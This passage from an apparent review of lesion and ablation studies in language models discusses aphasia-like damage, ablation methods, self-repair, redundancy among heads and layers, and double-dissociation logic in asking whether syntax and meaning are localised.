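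Chen and colleagues found that layers 24 to 32 made 38% of the contribution they measured. These layers make up over a quarter of the network, so this is only a moderate concentration, and it conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that late damage is harmless. Chen and colleagues also measured something different from Roll and colleagues. If late damage lowers the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.6, Chen and colleagues count a large effect. The models in Roll and colleagues' experiment would still have written the same text, because the right word remains the most probable one.

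### Comparisons with two types of aphasia

Some researchers hope to find a clearer division by comparing models with people who have aphasia, because two classical types of the condition look like separate failures of grammar and meaning. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out much of the grammar, but understand speech relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense.

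In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for this division in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a router picks eight of them for each token. They replaced the weights of one expert at a time with random values, then tested the model on 26 syntactic patterns from BLiMP and on sentence similarity, scored as the correlation between the model's ratings and people's.

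Of the 1,024 experts, 1,020 lowered the syntax score when damaged and 551 lowered the similarity score, though nearly all the effects were tiny. One expert in the first layer was the most important for both tests. Damaging it lowered syntax from 75.4% to 71.8% and similarity from 0.569 to 0.447. The lists of the 15 most important experts for each test had four in common, whereas two random lists of 15 would usually share none.

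The researchers left these four out and then damaged groups of experts. Damaging the tenth that mattered most for similarity, about 55 experts, reduced the similarity score to 0.107. Damaging the tenth that mattered most for syntax, about 100 experts, reduced the syntax score to 57.4%. The model lost about 81% of its above-chance similarity score and 71% of its above-chance syntax score. These results do not show a double dissociation, because the researchers report each group's effect only on the test used to select it, and damage to the "semantic" experts could have lowered syntax just as much.

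Their next study started from patients' speech. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, trained OLMoE and OLMo, a similar model without experts, on transcripts of people with each type of aphasia. They ranked the experts in OLMoE and groups of MLP neurons in OLMo by how much they contributed to learning the transcripts:

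$$\text{score}(u) = \sum_{\theta \in u} \sum_{s} \left| g_\theta^{(s)}\, \theta^{(s)} \right|$$

Here $\theta^{(s)}$ is a weight in unit $u$ at training step $s$, and $g_\theta^{(s)}$ is its gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to that weight. They then damaged up to 2% of units in the models they had started with and gave those models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored out of 100. Targeted damage lowered the score more than damage to the same number of random units.

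In OLMo, damaging the units for Broca's aphasia eventually lowered the score about as much as damaging the units for Wernicke's aphasia. In OLMoE, the score fell faster when the Wernicke units were damaged. Wang and colleagues conclude that experts make language functions easier to separate. But an overall score measures only the severity of an impairment, so a faster drop doesn't show that one set of units supports meaning and the other grammar. The evidence for different kinds of impairment comes mainly from sample answers, such as OLMoE answering only "Yes" to "How are you today?" when its Broca units were damaged.

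Roll and colleagues object that a resemblance to a type of aphasia can hide large differences. They applied their checklist to 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia and found very different symptoms.

| Symptom | People | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Straying off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

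The symptoms also combined differently in models than in humans. In a smaller set of expert-labelled texts, 50 of 306 human samples matched a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 model samples.

Broca's aphasia most closely resembled damage to the gate matrices, and Wernicke's most closely resembled damage to the up matrices, but neither match was statistically reliable. Both are MLP matrices, so even if the matches are real, they wouldn't be evidence that attention handles grammar and the MLP layers handle meaning. The only match that survived correction for multiple comparisons was between damage to the key matrices and anomic aphasia, in which people mainly have trouble finding words. But the responses of people without aphasia also resembled key damage more than any other kind of damage.

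*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows that damage to attention alone can imitate both Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. It describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's output resemble a given type of aphasia when it retells Cinderella or explains how to make a sandwich. A classifier trained on patients' transcripts classified the output, with a separate category for text that looks broken in ways no patient's speech does. The search succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts for Broca's aphasia and 13 of 14 for Wernicke's. Including a third target, aphasia of any type, it succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts, compared with 25 for a similar search over weights. The sets of heads for the different types overlapped considerably.

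A search like this continues until it finds damage with the desired effect, so it can't show what attention damage usually does. But researchers have produced text resembling both types of aphasia by damaging either only attention heads or only parts of MLP layers. We therefore can't tell from the style of the damaged text which part holds grammar or meaning.

### Freezing all three parts during training

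In older work, *Not all parameters are born equal* (Bogoychev, 2020) froze one or two of the three parts (embeddings, attention and MLP layers) at random values while the rest of the model trained. Most of the experiments used Turkish-to-English translation models, and one set used a language model. The table gives BLEU scores for the translation models, where higher is better, and perplexity for the language models, where lower is better.

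| Parts frozen | Translation (BLEU) | Language modelling (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 37.4 |
| Embeddings | 22.6 | 118.4 |
| Attention | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| MLP layers | 23.2 | 50.3 |
| Embeddings and MLP layers | 21.5 | 209.3 |
| Embeddings and attention | 20.8 | 157.3 |
| Attention and MLP layers | 4.4 | 131.7 |

In translation, the model worked fairly well when any one part was left untrained. Either attention or the MLP layers could do most of the learning alone, but the embeddings could not. Bogoychev concludes that attention and MLP layers are largely interchangeable. Which mattered more depended on their size. With smaller MLP layers, a model that trained only its attention scored 21.6 and one that trained only its MLP layers scored 18.0. With smaller attention matrices, the attention-only model scored 17.0 and the MLP-only model scored 21.3.

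In language modelling, freezing the embeddings did by far the most harm. Bogoychev's models also used the embedding table as their output matrix, so freezing it left every word the model could predict with a fixed, random output vector. Bochkov's models, which had fixed input codes but a trainable output matrix, lost only a few points on most tests. Much of the rise in perplexity may therefore come from freezing the output matrix.

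Like Bochkov's experiments, this one can't show what a trained model relies on. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) notes more generally that zeroing a component after training differs from training without it. BLEU and perplexity also don't separate grammar from meaning.

### Why damaging the embeddings is different

No published study seems to have damaged the embeddings, attention and MLP layers of one trained model and then tested syntax and meaning separately. One difficulty is that removing the embeddings, unlike removing attention or MLP layers, removes the input itself.

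When researchers zero one attention or MLP layer, the residual stream still carries the original words and everything the other layers add. Zeroing the whole embedding table leaves only the position of each token. In a model like GPT-2, "The boy that holds the keys" and any other six-token text then produce identical vectors in every layer. GPT-2 also uses the table as its output matrix, so every token in the vocabulary would get the same probability. Scores on syntax and meaning would both fall to chance, regardless of where the model stores its knowledge of either.

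Zeroing a quarter of the rows in the embedding table would probably harm most sentences far more than zeroing a quarter of the numbers in every row, although both remove the same number of weights. Zeroing whole rows deletes a quarter of the vocabulary. If the rows are chosen at random, a sentence of six different words has an 18% chance ($0.75^6$) of keeping all of them. Zeroing part of every row leaves each word with most of its vector, which may be enough to identify the word in later layers.

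The embedding table also serves the whole network, while Roll and colleagues damaged one matrix in one layer at a time. For a fairer comparison, researchers would need to damage attention or the MLP layers throughout the network. In models that use the same table for input and output, they would also need to copy it first, so they could damage the input copy without changing the output copy.

### Graded damage to the embeddings

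Adding random noise to the embeddings would blur the words without deleting them. What fails first should depend on how far apart the table keeps different words. Suppose that singular and plural nouns lie 4 units apart along one direction, and that later layers treat anything past the midpoint as plural. If the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the chance that a singular noun ends up on the plural side is

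$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{4}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 2% for $\sigma = 1$ and 16% for $\sigma = 2$. Words with similar meanings, such as "horrible" and "terrible", are probably closer together than that, so noise should confuse them first. Such a mistake would hardly affect agreement or the general sense of a sentence. With more noise, the order in which agreement and word similarity fail would show how robustly the table encodes each, but not whether attention or the MLP layers also store information about them.

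Swapping embeddings would allow more specific predictions. Researchers could give each content word the vector of another word with the same class and inflection, so that the model processes "The boy that holds the keys" as if it were "The lamp that cooks the ideas", a nonce sentence like those of Gulordava and colleagues. Agreement should stay fairly accurate, while scores on word similarity should fall sharply. Researchers could also keep the word but change its inflection, giving "boy" the vector of "boys". That should disrupt agreement while leaving most of the meaning intact.

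| Damage to the input embeddings | What is left | Expected effect on agreement | Expected effect on word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the whole table | Position only | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing |
| Add a little noise | Nearly everything | Small | Small |
| Swap words of the same class and inflection | Class, number and tense | Small in simple sentences | Very large |
| Swap singular and plural forms | Most of the meaning | Large | Small |

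A paraphrase test would have to use paraphrases with few words in common. If "boy" becomes "lamp" everywhere, two sentences that both contain "boy" still share a word after the swap, and a model could match them without understanding either.

If both swaps had the expected effects, they would demonstrate a double dissociation within the embedding table. Later layers would be using both the grammatical and the semantic information in the embeddings, and researchers could change one without much affecting the other. This would not show that the table stores more of either than attention or the MLP layers do.

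*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) tests small models on BLiMP after deleting function words such as "the" and "of", or after blocking attention to and from them. Some of the models were trained on altered versions of English. Deletion lowered scores most in models trained with natural function words, so these models had evidently learned to use them as cues to grammar. Blocking attention also cut the function words off from the rest of the sentence, but its results were less consistent between training runs.

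## How much does the result depend on how a part is removed?

When researchers remove a part of a trained model, they have to replace its output with some value, even if only zero, because later layers still read the residual stream. The damage studies described so far used zeros, averages, random values, noise and flattened attention. Both the choice of replacement and the number of parts removed at once can change which parts look important.

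### Four replacements

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares a new replacement for a part's output with three common ones. Let $A(x)$ be the part's normal output on text $x$, and let $M(x; a)$ be the model's prediction when the vector $a$ replaces that output.

| Ablation | Replacement $a$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}[A(X')]$, the average output over many texts |
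| Resample | $A(X')$, the output on another text drawn at random |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}(M(X; a), M(X))$ |

The importance of the part is how much the replacement raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$, measured against the intact model's own predictions:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X; a), M(X)) - \mathcal{L}(M(X), M(X))\big]$$

Optimal ablation replaces a part's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No replacement that ignores the current text can do better, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of different constants, and that average can't be lower than the loss of the best constant.

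An invented example shows how much the removal method can matter. Suppose a head outputs a value $v$, which is 5 for a singular subject and 7 for a plural one, and both are equally common. Later layers turn $v$ into log-odds of $4(6 - v)$ for "goes" against "go". The loss is the negative log probability of the correct verb.

| Replacement | Value | Correct verb, singular subject | Correct verb, plural subject | Average loss |
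|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 or 7 | 98% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Zero | 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 12.0 |
| Mean | 6 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Resample | 5 or 7 at random | 98% or 2% | 98% or 2% | 2.02 |

All three replacements remove exactly the same information, but zero ablation makes the head look about 18 times as important as mean ablation does. Zero is far outside the head's normal range, and the later layers happen to treat it as a very strong signal that the subject is singular. If researchers checked only which verb is more probable, accuracy would be 50% for all three replacements. Accuracy on balanced minimal pairs can therefore fail to show a very large difference in loss.

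The mean is also the optimal constant in this example, but only because singular and plural subjects are equally common. If 80% of subjects were singular, the mean would be 5.4 and the optimal constant would be about 5.65.

Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of inserting a misleading value "spoofing". To see how much each contributes, they scored the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They compared the scores with those from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a part's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

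| Ablation | Optimal score as a share of this score, median part | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median part, nearly nine-tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from the inserted value rather than the missing information. The ranking of the parts changed along with their scores. These figures come from one task in one small model. The task tests neither agreement nor word meaning, so the shares may be quite different for grammar.

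Optimal ablation can also hide a head's role in linguistic tests if the sentences are not balanced for the property being studied. If every test sentence had a singular subject, the best constant in the example would be close to 5 or below it, and removing the head would not hurt performance. Researchers therefore need to choose the constant on balanced sentences. The method is also slower. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts the vector for up to 1,000 training steps for each part.

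Counterfactual ablation needs no training and works well for testing subject-verb agreement. To test a head on "The boy that holds the keys", researchers could replace its output with the output it produces on "The boys that hold the keys", which differs in little except grammatical number. The right matching sentence is less obvious for a test of word meaning.

### Disruption as well as lost information

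The inserted value can also conflict with the rest of the residual stream. Zeroing a head may leave the stream in a state that no text could produce, which the later layers were never trained to handle. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. A fall in accuracy then reflects both the loss of what the part supplied and the disruption that unfamiliar input causes in the rest of the model.

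Mean ablation usually reduces this problem, but not always. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set units in the residual stream to an average instead of zero, ablating random units did much more harm than it had with zeros, so the selected units stood out less from random ones.

Roll and colleagues got similar results when they set weights to their mean instead of zero, but this check gives little reassurance about the out-of-distribution problem. The mean of a whole weight matrix is almost zero. In the one Gemma model they checked, the replacement values had only 0.2% of the magnitude of the original weights, so the two treatments were nearly the same. When they used the mean of each row or column instead, the difference between key damage and MLP damage matched the zero-ablation result much less closely (a cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.81 for the overall mean).

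The effect of zeroing a matrix also depends on which matrix in the head is zeroed. Zeroing the value matrix stops the head from adding anything to the residual stream. Zeroing the key matrix gives all visible positions the same attention score, so the head still copies information but draws equally from each position. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) imposes this uniform attention directly, by giving each of the $i + 1$ visible positions a weight of $1/(i+1)$, and calls it mean ablation. Two studies that both report "mean ablation of attention heads" may therefore have used different interventions.

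### How later parts compensate

Self-repair has the opposite effect and makes a removed part look less important than it was. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit (the score before the softmax) of its top answer.

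In the intact model, they first multiplied each layer's output by the output matrix. This gives the layer's direct effect, the amount it adds to the answer's logit, not counting its influence through later layers. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, ran the rest of the model, and added up the changes in the direct effects of all the later layers.

If nothing compensated, removing a layer should lower the logit by at least its direct effect, since later layers might also have depended on it. In most layers the logit fell by less. McGrath and colleagues found two reasons:

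- A later attention layer did more. In one example, they removed attention layer 18 and layer 20 increased its own contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.
- Later MLP layers did less. Some of them normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was gone.

Together these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. The response was very regular in places. After damage to layer 23, the response explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' direct effects. An earlier suggestion was that models may learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair.

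Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect when they removed single heads, on ordinary text instead of questions about facts. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but replacing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, though it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

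Part of the repair doesn't come from any head or MLP layer. Before the output matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the vector shorter, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and the division enlarges everything that remains. If no other part changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

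Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

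The type of ablation matters here too. Ablating one head in a small Pythia model shortened the vector in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation, measured on the tokens where the head mattered most. Some of the apparent compensation is therefore a side effect of the ablation itself.

In the MLP layers, a few neurons often did much of the repair. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the neuron that contributed most to the repair restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The repairing neurons varied from prompt to prompt, so researchers can't simply remove a fixed set of them along with the head.

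### Do layers correct each other without damage?

Neither study explains why a model can compensate for damage that doesn't occur in normal use. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer improves a running guess at the next word. If one head doesn't make an improvement, the residual stream still indicates that it is needed, and a later head can make it. They also give evidence against this as a general account. For example, later heads don't seem to make up for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token.

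*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea that repair arises from normal processing. In undamaged models from five of seven families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the additions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean they were unrelated. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. OLMo 7B learned it during training, as it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

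To test whether one layer causes the other's response, they changed the strength of a layer's addition $a$ before the next layer read it:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{before}} + (1 + \alpha)\,a$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles a layer's addition, and the next layer then opposed it more strongly. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the addition, and the next layer then sometimes added a vector in the same direction as the missing one, mostly in the early layers. This looks like self-repair, but Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a whole layer's addition is an extreme change and that the compensation may have a separate cause.

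The reversal was also selective. Of the fifty directions that contributed most to a layer's addition, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others. Ablating a layer therefore removes both information that would have lasted and information that the next layer would have deleted anyway.

None of these three studies tested grammar. The closest result is from Lasri and colleagues, who found that blocking attention in one layer hardly affected agreement, but blocking it in many layers harmed agreement a lot. Self-repair would produce this pattern, but so would several layers that each copy the noun's number even when nothing is blocked.

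### Two heads with the same information

Suppose two heads each carry the subject's number to the verb, and the MLP layer that reads it needs only one copy. In a chain, by contrast, one head carries the number and an MLP layer turns it into a verb form, so the model needs both the head and the layer.

| Arrangement | Both parts work | One works | Neither works | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one |
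|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads with the same information | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 points | 50 points |
| Head and MLP layer in a chain | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50 points | 0 points |

If researchers remove only one of the two heads, that head looks irrelevant, although the model can only guess when both are gone. If they remove both heads and then restore one, that head seems to do everything. In the chain, the results are reversed. Averaging the loss from removing a part and the gain from restoring it gives every part 25 points in both arrangements. This hides the difference between the arrangements, so it is better to report the loss and the gain separately.

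Self-repair and duplicate heads produce the same accuracy after one head is removed, but in self-repair the second head is inactive until then. Researchers can tell the two apart by measuring the second head's output before and after they remove the first, since it changes only in self-repair.

Duplicated information can also create a false contrast between grammar and meaning. Suppose two attention heads both carry agreement information, and one of them also carries word meaning that no other part supplies. Removing that head would harm the model's handling of meaning but leave agreement intact, even though the head carries both.

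### Removing and swapping whole layers

Whole layers also partly substitute for each other. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that the middle layers of trained models are surprisingly uniform, and that models can still do some kinds of tasks when researchers skip layers or change their order.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) measured how perplexity rises as more layers are removed. In GPT-2 medium, removing layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, respectively. Removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% sum of the separate increases. The layers partly compensated for each other's removal, but far less than the two heads in the example.

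Garcia's main question was what it means for two layers to be equivalent. One test copies layer $j$'s weights over layer $i$'s, which shows whether $j$ can do $i$'s job. Another makes the two layers trade places, which shows whether their order matters. Both tests measure how far the model's predictions $p$ move, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

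$$d_{\text{replace}} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftarrow j}), \qquad d_{\text{swap}} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftrightarrow j})$$

For replacement, Garcia took the worse of the two directions. Garcia then used each test to choose three layers to delete and compared the resulting increases in perplexity.

| How the three layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement test | 48.1% | 39.1% |
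| Swap test | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| At random (one set) | 17.2% | 40.4% |

In Qwen, the replacement test selected late layers (28, 31 and 32), and removing them raised perplexity more than removing a random set. The swap test selected layers 15, 17 and 20, whose removal raised perplexity fairly little. In Llama, perplexity rose by about the same amount whether the layers were selected by either test or at random. Whether a layer counts as redundant therefore depends on both the test and the model. Perplexity is averaged over everything a model predicts, so a layer whose removal raises it only slightly could still matter a good deal for a rare construction.

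### Larger models

If larger models have more spare parts, the same ablation should harm them less. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Too Big to Fail* with the four sizes of GPT-2. They ranked the attention heads by how strongly each responded to training on people's descriptions of a picture. They then switched off a growing share of heads, half from the top of the ranking and half from the bottom, and measured perplexity on other descriptions by healthy speakers.

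The small model got worse steadily from the start. The largest two changed little until about 40 to 50% of their heads were switched off, and then got worse quickly.

The researchers also compared each damaged model with its intact version to distinguish descriptions by people with dementia from those by healthy speakers. This worked best with 12 of 144 heads removed in the small model (8%), 92 of 384 in the medium (24%), 388 of 720 in the large (54%) and 1,080 of 1,200 in the largest (90%). Accuracy at these points was similar, at 81 to 83%. The exact shares are uncertain because the test had only 48 descriptions and accuracy fluctuated after its peak. The perplexity curves are stronger evidence that large models tolerate the loss of more heads.

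Li and colleagues also masked columns of the token embedding table, which removes the same entries from every word's vector. All four models kept nearly their full performance until 40 to 50% of the columns were gone, then collapsed. Model size made no significant difference. The early robustness would make sense if a partial vector is still enough to tell words apart. The study didn't measure grammar or word meaning separately, so it can't show which fails first.

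Roll and colleagues' results also depend on model size. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but the difference between attention and MLP damage reappeared when they damaged several layers together. Removing a quarter of the weights in the gate matrices produced repetition loops in 41% of responses, compared with 2% for removing the same share from the key matrices. The model has 28 layers, only two more than the Gemma model in their main experiment, so its resilience to single-layer damage can't come mainly from each layer being a smaller part of the network. However, the symptom checklist detects only changes in the model's text and could miss smaller changes in its probabilities.

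If ablating a single layer of a large model has no effect, this is weak evidence that the layer contributes nothing. Models of different sizes are also hard to compare this way, because the same ablation may severely impair one model and barely affect another.

### Controls for the amount and type of damage

Damaging random weights is the most common control, but its result can depend on what researchers measure. When Roll and colleagues damaged Gemma's key matrices, responses became much shorter than when they damaged the same number of random weights. But the share of responses with at least one symptom was similar, at 80% after damage to the key matrices and 83% after damage to random weights.

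Damaging equal numbers of weights doesn't guarantee equal disruption, so Roll and colleagues also paired MLP damage with attention damage that moved the next-token probabilities by a similar amount. Across 96 pairs from two models, the symptom profiles still differed by a median of 28.3 points, compared with 3.73 points in their main result. Much of the 28.3 points could be noise. Each of these profiles rests on only 20 prompts, so one changed response moves a symptom's rate by 5 points. In a separate check with ten symptoms, changing only which random weights they zeroed shifted the profile by 13.5 points on average, compared with 17.3 points between key and MLP damage. Noise is less of a problem for Kong and colleagues, who matched two groups of neurons by perplexity, because they scored the models on large sets of minimal pairs.

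Using several types of ablation helps separate the effect of losing a head's information from the effect of disrupting the model. If a head matters under zero, mean and resample ablation, the result is unlikely to depend on one unusual replacement value. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or keeping the normalisation scale at its original value. Researchers can also hold later parts at their original outputs, which prevents self-repair but measures only the head's direct effect.

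To detect duplicates, researchers have to remove parts in groups. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* does this by flattening random sets of four, six or eight heads in a model with eight heads per layer, using three sets of each size at every layer. Random sets are practical but may miss a specific pair. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the groups get larger.

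### Locating a fact and editing it

Restoring a part can reveal contributions that removal alone misses when other parts duplicate them. In causal tracing, a method from research on factual knowledge, researchers add noise to the embeddings of a name so that the model no longer gives the right fact about it. They then restore the original vector at one layer and position and measure how far the right answer recovers. A strong recovery suggests that the restored vector carries the fact.

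*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing results gave almost no guidance about which MLP layer to edit to change a fact. The layer with the strongest recovery was not reliably the best one to edit. Many earlier studies had confirmed a location by changing the weights there and checking that the model's answer changed. The paper points out that this check doesn't show that the edit had to be there or that no other layer would have worked better.

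The two results can both be right. Tracing finds a point where information about the fact is present and sufficient to produce the answer, whereas an edit only has to change the final prediction. It can do that at many places in the model, including layers that had no role in supplying the original fact. Li and Janson later reported that optimal ablation is better than earlier methods at identifying the parts that matter for recalling facts, but a part that matters more for recall is not necessarily a better place to edit.

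The same is true of subject-verb agreement. Researchers could turn "goes" into "go" by changing the grammatical number in the embedding of "boy", in what an attention head copies from it, or in the last MLP layer before the verb. Success at any of these points would show that they can control the verb from there, but not that the model normally stores the subject's number there.

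## When does a difference in damage show a difference in location?

Suppose researchers damage one part of a model, part A, and its syntax score falls by 15 points while its semantics score falls by 5. It is tempting to conclude that A holds more syntax than meaning. That conclusion needs four premises, and researchers often leave the last one unstated:

1. Damage to A really lowers the syntax score more than the semantics score.
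2. The two tests are equally sensitive to damage.
3. The damage to A is comparable to the damage to the part they compare it with, part B.
4. If the model needs a part to pass a test, that part holds the information the test is about.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check. If a model gets 80% of items right, the standard error of its score is about 1.3 points with 1,000 independent items and 6.3 points with 40. The gap between two drops in accuracy depends on four such scores, so with 40 items per test a gap of 10 points could be due to chance.

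### One store, two unequal losses

Premise 2 can fail even with perfect measurements. Imagine that a syntax test and a semantics test depend on the same information in the same part of the model. The margin $m$ of a test is the average lead of the right answer over the wrong one, in units of how much that lead varies between items. If the lead follows a normal curve, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(m)$$

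where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Let the syntax test be easy, with a margin of 3, and the semantics test hard, with a margin of 1. Damage weakens the shared information, so both margins shrink in the same proportion.

| Shared information left | Syntax | Semantics | Loss on syntax | Loss on semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.9% | 84.1% | – | – |
| Half | 93.3% | 69.1% | 7 points | 15 points |
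| A quarter | 77.3% | 59.9% | 23 points | 24 points |
| An eighth | 64.6% | 55.0% | 35 points | 29 points |

When half the information is gone, the semantics score has dropped about twice as many points as the syntax score, even though both tests rely on the same store and lost the same share of information. The syntax score dropped less because that test is easier and requires less of the information.

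The last row shows why premise 3 also matters. Under heavy damage, the syntax score falls more because the semantics score started only 34 points above guessing. Suppose damage to attention halves the shared information and damage to the MLP layers cuts it to an eighth. Attention would then wrongly appear to store meaning, and the MLP layers would wrongly appear to store syntax.

Converting the scores back into margins would remove the illusion here, since both margins fall by the same proportion. The conversion is less reliable with real tests, because the lead may not follow a normal curve and a few errors change the estimate a lot when scores are near 100%. One error in 1,000 items gives a margin of 3.1, and five errors give 2.6.

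### Why neuropsychologists prefer double dissociations

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, met this problem long before language model researchers did. They call damage that impairs one task but spares another a single dissociation. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the everyday example of someone with an injured knee, who may walk normally but run badly. It would be a mistake to infer from this that walking doesn't depend on the knee.

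Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes an older example from the psychologist Karl Lashley. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, wherever the damage was. Rats could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half of the cortex.

In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a pair of opposite cases and called this a double dissociation. For example, one lesion impairs visual discrimination but not touch, and a lesion elsewhere impairs touch but not vision. The second case would be difficult to explain if the visual task were simply harder.

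Two patients with memory problems show how useful such a pair can be. After brain surgery, the patient HM could repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned pairs of words normally. In the dominant theory of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, so when the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he replied that such a case was theoretically impossible.

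Shallice later showed that some double dissociations are still compatible with a single store. The "half" and "eighth" rows of the table are an example, because semantics loses more in one and syntax in the other. But the heavier damage gives lower scores on both tests. To exclude this explanation, the scores have to cross over:

$$\text{syntax}_A < \text{syntax}_B \quad \text{and} \quad \text{semantics}_A > \text{semantics}_B$$

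where the subscript is the damaged part. If both tests depend on one store and more damage never helps, whichever lesion leaves less of the store must do at least as badly on both tests, so no crossover can occur.

### A crossover without separate stores

A crossover rules out a single store, but it doesn't show that each task has its own. In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) built a small network that demonstrates this. People with deep dyslexia usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. The patient PW, for instance, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. CAV, the only known patient with the opposite pattern, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words.

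The network learned to read 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". It represented meaning with 98 features, such as "made of metal" or "has duration". Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7, on the assumption that people can say more about what a concrete word refers to.

A direct pathway led from the letters through ten intermediate units to the semantic units. Another ten "clean-up" units exchanged activation with the semantic units, which pulled a rough pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. A second network turned the meaning into a pronunciation. Plaut and Shallice removed a random 5% to 70% of the connections at one place at a time, and repeated this 50 times for each place and severity.

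| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 20% from semantic to clean-up units | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| 70% from semantic to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

In the first and last rows, the network does better on concrete words after damage to the direct pathway than after severe damage to the clean-up pathway, but worse on abstract words. Yet neither kind of word has its own part of the network, and both kinds use both pathways.

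Plaut and Shallice explain the result by how much each kind of word relies on each pathway. Abstract words have so few features that they activate the clean-up units only weakly and depend mainly on the direct pathway. Concrete words get strong support from the clean-up units, so the network can still get them right when the direct pathway's initial output is poor, but it does worse on them when that support is lost. Consistent with this account, the clean-up units were close to fully on or off for concrete words and stayed near the middle of their range for abstract ones.

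The same could happen in a transformer. If syntax tests depend more on moving information between words and semantics tests depend more on processing each word, then damaging attention could hurt syntax more and damaging the MLP layers could hurt semantics more, even if both parts contribute to both abilities.

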